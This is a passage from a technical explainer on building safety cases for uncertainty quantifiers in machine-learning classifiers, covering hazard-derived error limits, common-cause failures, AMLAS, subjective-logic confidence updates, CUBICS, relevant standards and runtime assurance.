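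An operator can avoid these problems by monitoring the errors themselves, but that takes labels and time. Suppose a new scanner raises the selective risk in the worked example from 0.43% to 2%. Even a betting monitor designed with both rates known in advance would typically need about 200 labelled accepted cases to reach 20 units, and about four of those outputs would be wrong. If the clinic accepts 100 outputs a day and learns each true diagnosis ten weeks later, the alarm sounds around day 72. By then the system has accepted about 144 wrong outputs, compared with about 31 at the old rate.

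## What a safety case requires of an uncertainty quantifier

Whether a clinic can tolerate 144 wrong outputs before an alarm depends on how much harm a wrong output can do. A safety case therefore starts from a hazard, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, and works back to a limit on the errors the quantifier may miss.

### From the hazard to the quantifier

Suppose a car's classifier produces 100 safety-relevant outputs an hour and one in 1,000 is wrong. That makes 0.1 errors an hour. Suppose also that every accepted error is dangerous, and that the safety analysis tolerates one accepted dangerous error in ten million hours. (This is ten times looser than the limit Goldman and Tsotsos give for road vehicles.) The share of errors that the quantifier may miss is then

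(1 / 10,000,000) / 0.1 = 1 / 1,000,000.

The quantifier in the worked example misses one error in five. In this car, it would let an error through every 50 hours.

A second safeguard relaxes the requirement. Suppose a radar can trigger the brakes and fails to prevent harm from one accepted error in 1,000. If its failures are independent of the quantifier's, the two failure rates multiply, so the quantifier can miss one error in 1,000 and still meet the requirement. The table gives other ways to reach the same overall rate. The last column gives the driving time needed to show with 95% confidence that the quantifier meets its required rate, if the errors are independent and the quantifier catches all of them.

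| Errors the quantifier may miss | Failures allowed to the safeguard | Driving time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 290 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 hours |
| 1 in a million | no safeguard | 30 million hours |

A fleet of 1,000 cars could drive 30,000 hours in little more than a day, although someone would then have to check three million outputs. Driving 30 million hours would take the same fleet 3.4 years without stopping, and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

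Relaxing the assumption about danger does not shorten the data collection. If only one error in 100 is dangerous, the quantifier can be allowed to miss one dangerous error in 10,000 instead of one in a million. But dangerous errors are then 100 times rarer, so collecting enough of them still takes 30 million hours.

### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the quantifier and the radar fail independently. Suppose that 0.1% of the classifier's errors occur when wet snow covers both the camera and the radar, and that both safeguards miss all of these errors but catch all others. Each safeguard then misses one error in 1,000, as required, but both miss the same errors. The car therefore has an accepted dangerous error every 10,000 hours, a thousand times the tolerable rate.

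The safeguards can fail together too often even if their failures only partly overlap. Suppose snow causes 1% of the classifier's errors and also makes each safeguard miss a tenth of those errors, independently of the other. Each safeguard still fails on only one error in 1,000, but both fail on 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times too many. Snow could cause 1% of the errors while covering the car for only 0.1% of the driving time, if the classifier is wrong ten times as often in snow.

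Engineers can't confirm independence just by testing the two safeguards together. Showing that both fail on at most one error in a million takes three million errors without a double failure, which again means 30 million hours. Engineers therefore have to argue for independence from the design, for instance by showing that the safeguards use different sensors, power supplies and training data. They can then test both safeguards under each common cause of failure they can think of, such as snow, low sun or a voltage drop. Another neural network that uses the same camera is a poor second safeguard, because neither network can recover what the camera failed to record.

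### The elements of a safety-assured quantifier

For the car in this example, the safety case would need:

1. **A bound tied to the hazard.** At the installed threshold, the quantifier misses at most one dangerous error in 1,000.
2. **An operational design domain**, the conditions in which the bound holds. It might cover roads with a limit of 50 km/h, no snow, and one model of camera with one version of the software.
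3. **Evidence with its confidence.** This could be 3,000 independent dangerous errors from that domain, all caught, along with separate tests for each foreseeable hazard.
4. **A check that the domain still applies**, for instance by comparing the car's position, the outside temperature and the state of the lens with the stated limits.
5. **A tested fallback** that can handle every rejection the quantifier may produce.

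*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) describes five steps for arriving at a bound, which are to collect the requirements, turn them into numerical acceptance criteria, choose or build a quantifier, and test it in two stages. A requirement such as "contribute to defensive driving" can't be tested until someone puts it into numbers. The paper's factory example is easier to put into numbers. A model inspects products and passes doubtful ones to a person, and fewer than one product in 10,000 may leave the plant with a defect.

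Suppose 1% of the products are defective and the model alone would pass 5% of those, or five in every 10,000 products. The quantifier then has to catch more than 80% of the model's errors. If it caught all of 14 such errors, that would show this with 95% confidence. The factory would have to examine about 28,000 products to find 14 errors, which is feasible for a mass producer. A quantifier can therefore meet a safety requirement with existing methods if the limit is modest and a person can inspect the rejected items.

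The evidence should include tests on combinations of conditions that are missing from the training data. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022), a master's thesis about aircraft on runways, proposes withholding random combinations from training and testing on them. For example, a network could be trained on rain by day and dry roads at night, then tested on rain at night. The thesis also proposes testing calibration within subgroups.

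The domain check can reduce the risk from common causes. In the second snow example, a check that stops the car 99% of the time when it snows would cut the double failures from one error in 10,000 to one in a million. This again assumes independence, so the check shouldn't rely on the camera.

The fallback needs its own risk limit. If the quantifier rejects 5% of correct outputs, the car falls back about five times an hour. If the fallback is an emergency stop, and one stop in a million causes a dangerous situation, these stops would cause one every 200,000 hours. That is 50 times the rate allowed for accepted errors, and it would be this high even if the quantifier rejected every error.

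The "dependable" estimates that uncertainty wrappers produce meet many of these requirements, but a wrapper doesn't supply the permitted error rate or any evidence that the fallback works.

### Doubts about the argument itself

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use the term "assurance uncertainty" for a lack of confidence that a safety argument is complete and valid. It includes doubt about the difference between the failure rate an engineer estimates and the one that occurs in use. They sort the doubts into four levels, which for a missed-error rate of one in 1,000 would be:

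- **Level 1:** chance in the world itself, so that the next 1,000 errors may include no missed one or three.
- **Level 2:** the precision of the estimate, which a confidence interval expresses.
- **Level 3:** the completeness and validity of the evidence, for instance whether the test errors include cyclists at dusk.
- **Level 4:** knowledge of how the system and its surroundings work, for instance whether anyone knows which conditions cause errors.

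A Clopper-Pearson bound deals with the first two levels. The other two depend mostly on judgement, so a narrow confidence interval can make an argument look stronger than it is.

Burton and Herd use out-of-distribution detection in a pedestrian detector as an example. To rely on this detection, a developer has to show that unfamiliar inputs will occur and affect safety, that the tests measure how well the system recognizes them as unfamiliar, and that recognizing them lowers the failure rate. Each claim requires a precise definition of "unfamiliar", which nobody has because nobody can fully specify what pedestrians look like. Unfamiliar inputs are also rare. Burton and Herd suggest simplifying the task so that the system detects every obstacle, human or not. They also recommend restricting the environment and continuing to collect field data. Simplifying the task seems the most useful, because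 it removes a difficult definition from the argument instead of adding evidence about it.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives the argument a structure. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, and then assuring the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. Each stage has a template for part of the safety case, with blanks for the details of the system. Paterson and colleagues insist that a safety claim makes sense only for a given system and environment, so an error rate that isn't tied to a hazard can't show that a component is safe.

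AMLAS also requires the people who manage the verification data to work independently of the developers. The data should over-represent realistic but difficult cases, such as a partly hidden stop sign in fog and low light. Such data is good for finding failures, but it can't support a simple statistical bound, which needs a random sample of the inputs the system receives in use. A safety case for a quantifier therefore needs both a random test sample for the bound and a separate set of difficult cases to find the quantifier's weaknesses.

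In their running example, Paterson and colleagues add artificial fog to images until a road-sign detector no longer meets its requirement. If the detector fails above a fog level of 0.5, that level can become a limit of the operational design domain. The car would then need to measure real fog on the same scale.

AMLAS breaks a claim of sufficient safety into claims about sufficient data and a sufficiently correct model. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, report the criticism that what is sufficient for one depends on the other. Similarly, nobody can judge whether a quantifier is good enough without considering the classifier. If the classifier's error rate drops from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the quantifier can miss ten times as large a share of errors without letting more errors through.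 Wolny and colleagues find a consensus among safety researchers in favour of safety cases, but acknowledge that the empirical evidence for their value is weak.

### Updating confidence with subjective logic

Subjective logic gives an engineer a way to attach numbers to the claims in a safety case and revise them as data arrive. It divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations in favour of the claim and s against it,

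belief = r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The 2 is the usual choice for a claim that is either true or false. If a quantifier catches 17 of 18 errors, belief is 0.85, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.10. If it catches 1,700 of 1,800, the same proportion, belief is 0.943, disbelief 0.055 and uncertainty only 0.001.

None of these numbers is an upper bound on the failure rate. If a quantifier catches 3,000 errors and misses none, disbelief is zero. The expected chance of a miss, by default half the uncertainty, is 0.033%, but the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound is 0.10%. Belief, disbelief and uncertainty together correspond to a probability distribution for the failure rate, from which an engineer can calculate almost the same bound.

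*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) applies this to a network that detects traffic cones in simulated driving. In design tests, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. Herd and Heinemann then raise the uncertainty by hand, because the formula accounts only for the number of observations, not for doubts about the quality of the data.

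To update the figures, they use a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that engineers attach to a claim. A camera frame violates the indicator if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the method does two things:

1. It adds the new evidence to the old, as ordinary statistics would.
2. It moves some belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the new evidence.

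If two of ten frames violate the indicator, adding the counts to the design figures lowers belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. The disbelief in the new evidence is 2/12, or 0.17. If the second step moves that share of the belief, belief drops to about 0.80. Herd and Heinemann chose this rule so that violations have an immediate effect and confidence recovers slowly.

The result is useful as an alarm but not as a failure rate: a belief of 0.80 doesn't mean that the network misses one cone in five. The combined figure mixes counts of cones with counts of frames. In the published procedure, a frame without cones counts as a success, so a long drive on an empty road would raise confidence in the detector. The simulator also supplies the position of every cone, but a real car would need another source to find out what its detector had missed.

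A rise in the number of outputs rejected for low confidence may be an early sign that conditions have changed, but a steady number doesn't show that they have stayed the same. In the satellite study by Lehmann et al., for example, cloud reduced confidence much less than accuracy.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep a separate set of figures for each situation, such as fog at dawn or dusk. They tested an object detector by counting how many of the people in BDD100K road images it found.

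| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected chance of finding a person | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall figure doesn't show that the detector found only five of the 22 people in fog. Herd and colleagues treat fog mainly as a situation with too little data, but 22 people are enough to suggest a real weakness. If the detector found 65% of people in fog too, it would find five or fewer out of 22 only about six times in 100,000. This assumes the cases are independent, though several of the people may be in the same image. An engineer could exclude fog from the operational design domain on this evidence alone.

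If a failure occurs when the car estimates an 80% chance of clear weather and a 20% chance of fog, CUBICS counts 0.8 of the failure toward clear weather and 0.2 toward fog. If the weather classifier often mistakes fog for clear weather, CUBICS would therefore count most of the failures in fog toward clear weather. Herd and colleagues also found that wrongly adding good results from clear days to the fog figures made the detector look better in fog. Even a small amount had a visible effect because there were so few real fog cases to outweigh it.

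CUBICS could monitor a quantifier in the same way, by counting caught and missed errors instead of people. The main obstacle is the number of situations. Ten conditions with three possible values each give 59,049 situations, more than twice the number of people in the test. Herd and colleagues also note that the method gives old and new data the same weight, so its confidence can stay high after performance has drifted. The method also can't represent a situation that nobody foresaw.

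### Standards and official guidance

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise without a fault, such as a camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian in glare. Burton and Herd report that it requires acceptance criteria for every safety goal and that these can be numerical, such as a tolerable accident rate. A developer would have to derive the limit for a quantifier from these criteria. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, criticised the standard's preliminary version for lacking strict criteria for uncertainty or out-of-distribution inputs.

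ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies to AI in road vehicles. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue before a full standard. According to Wolny and colleagues, it makes the safety case the central product of development and describes properties of AI systems that developers can use in building it.

Engineers working on industrial machinery have less published guidance to use. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a Technical Report, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a design tool, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. In May 2024, ISO/IEC registered Part 1 of a planned Technical Specification, TS 22440, to cover requirements. It proposed a separate Part 2 for guidance. Wolny and colleagues point out that neither TR 5469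 nor TS 22440 considers safety cases. They also list DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty quantification that describes the kinds of uncertainty machine learning introduces.

| Document | Type | Relevance to a quantifier |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | standard | requires acceptance criteria for each safety goal |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | preliminary specification | makes the safety case central |
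| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | informative report | covers conventional safeguards around AI |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | specification, in development in May 2024 | separates requirements from guidance |
| DIN SPEC 92005 | German specification | describes kinds of uncertainty |

Wolny and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act and its Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, set general safety objectives and leave the technical details to standards. Manufacturers don't have to follow those standards, but those that do are presumed to comply with the law. Whether a detector that protects people near a machine counts as high-risk AI may depend on whether such a standard exists for it.

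Valentin describes a 2020 roadmap in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) aimed to approve systems that assist pilots by 2025 and autonomous commercial flights by 2035. EASA's 2021 concept paper gave initial, non-binding guidance for the simplest applications, including how to assure the data and the learning process.

### Claiming no safety credit for the quantifier

Many safety engineers would avoid most of this work by using runtime assurance, in which a simple, independent monitor checks whether the system is close to a dangerous state and, if so, switches to a verified fallback. The safety case relies on the monitor and the fallback, so it would remain valid even if the classifier and the quantifier were always wrong.

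Rueß and Burton (2022) state in *Safe AI* that an emergency manoeuvre that begins in one of a defined set of safe states must also end in one. For a warehouse robot, a state could count as safe if the robot can stop before it reaches the nearest object. At 2 metres per second, a robot that takes 0.25 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 1.5 metres to stop. A laser scanner can trigger the stop whenever anything comes within that distance plus a margin, and it doesn't need to distinguish a person from a box. Engineers have established methods for estimating how often a scanner or a brake fails, but no quantifier has been shown to achieve an error rate anywhere near one in a million.

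The quantifier would still be useful here, because it could slow the robot early and so prevent many emergency stops. The engineer would only have to show that it can't cause harm, for instance by making the robot brake so hard that its load falls off.

The argument for runtime assurance is strongest for slow machines that can stop safely and whose hazards a simple sensor can measure. It is weaker on a motorway. Paterson and colleagues describe a car that stops abruptly in the main carriageway in response to a sign meant only for traffic leaving the motorway. Stopping is the danger here, and recognising the mistake requires understanding the sign. In Rueß and Burton's example of an emergency brake, the brake uses machine learning to recognise the situation, so it needs the same kind of evidence as the system it protects. It also cannot hand the decision to the driver, because people react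 too slowly.

Simple monitors also work only for quantities a sensor can measure. A circular saw has to let wood reach the blade but keep hands away, so a scanner that stopped the saw for every object would make it useless. For medical images, no simple sensor can tell whether a scan shows a tumour. The independent safeguard would have to be a second reader for every scan, as in the Thai study where specialists read every image, which would lose most of the time the classifier was meant to save. A clinic that wants to save that time has to claim some safety credit for the quantifier and collect evidence to support the claim.
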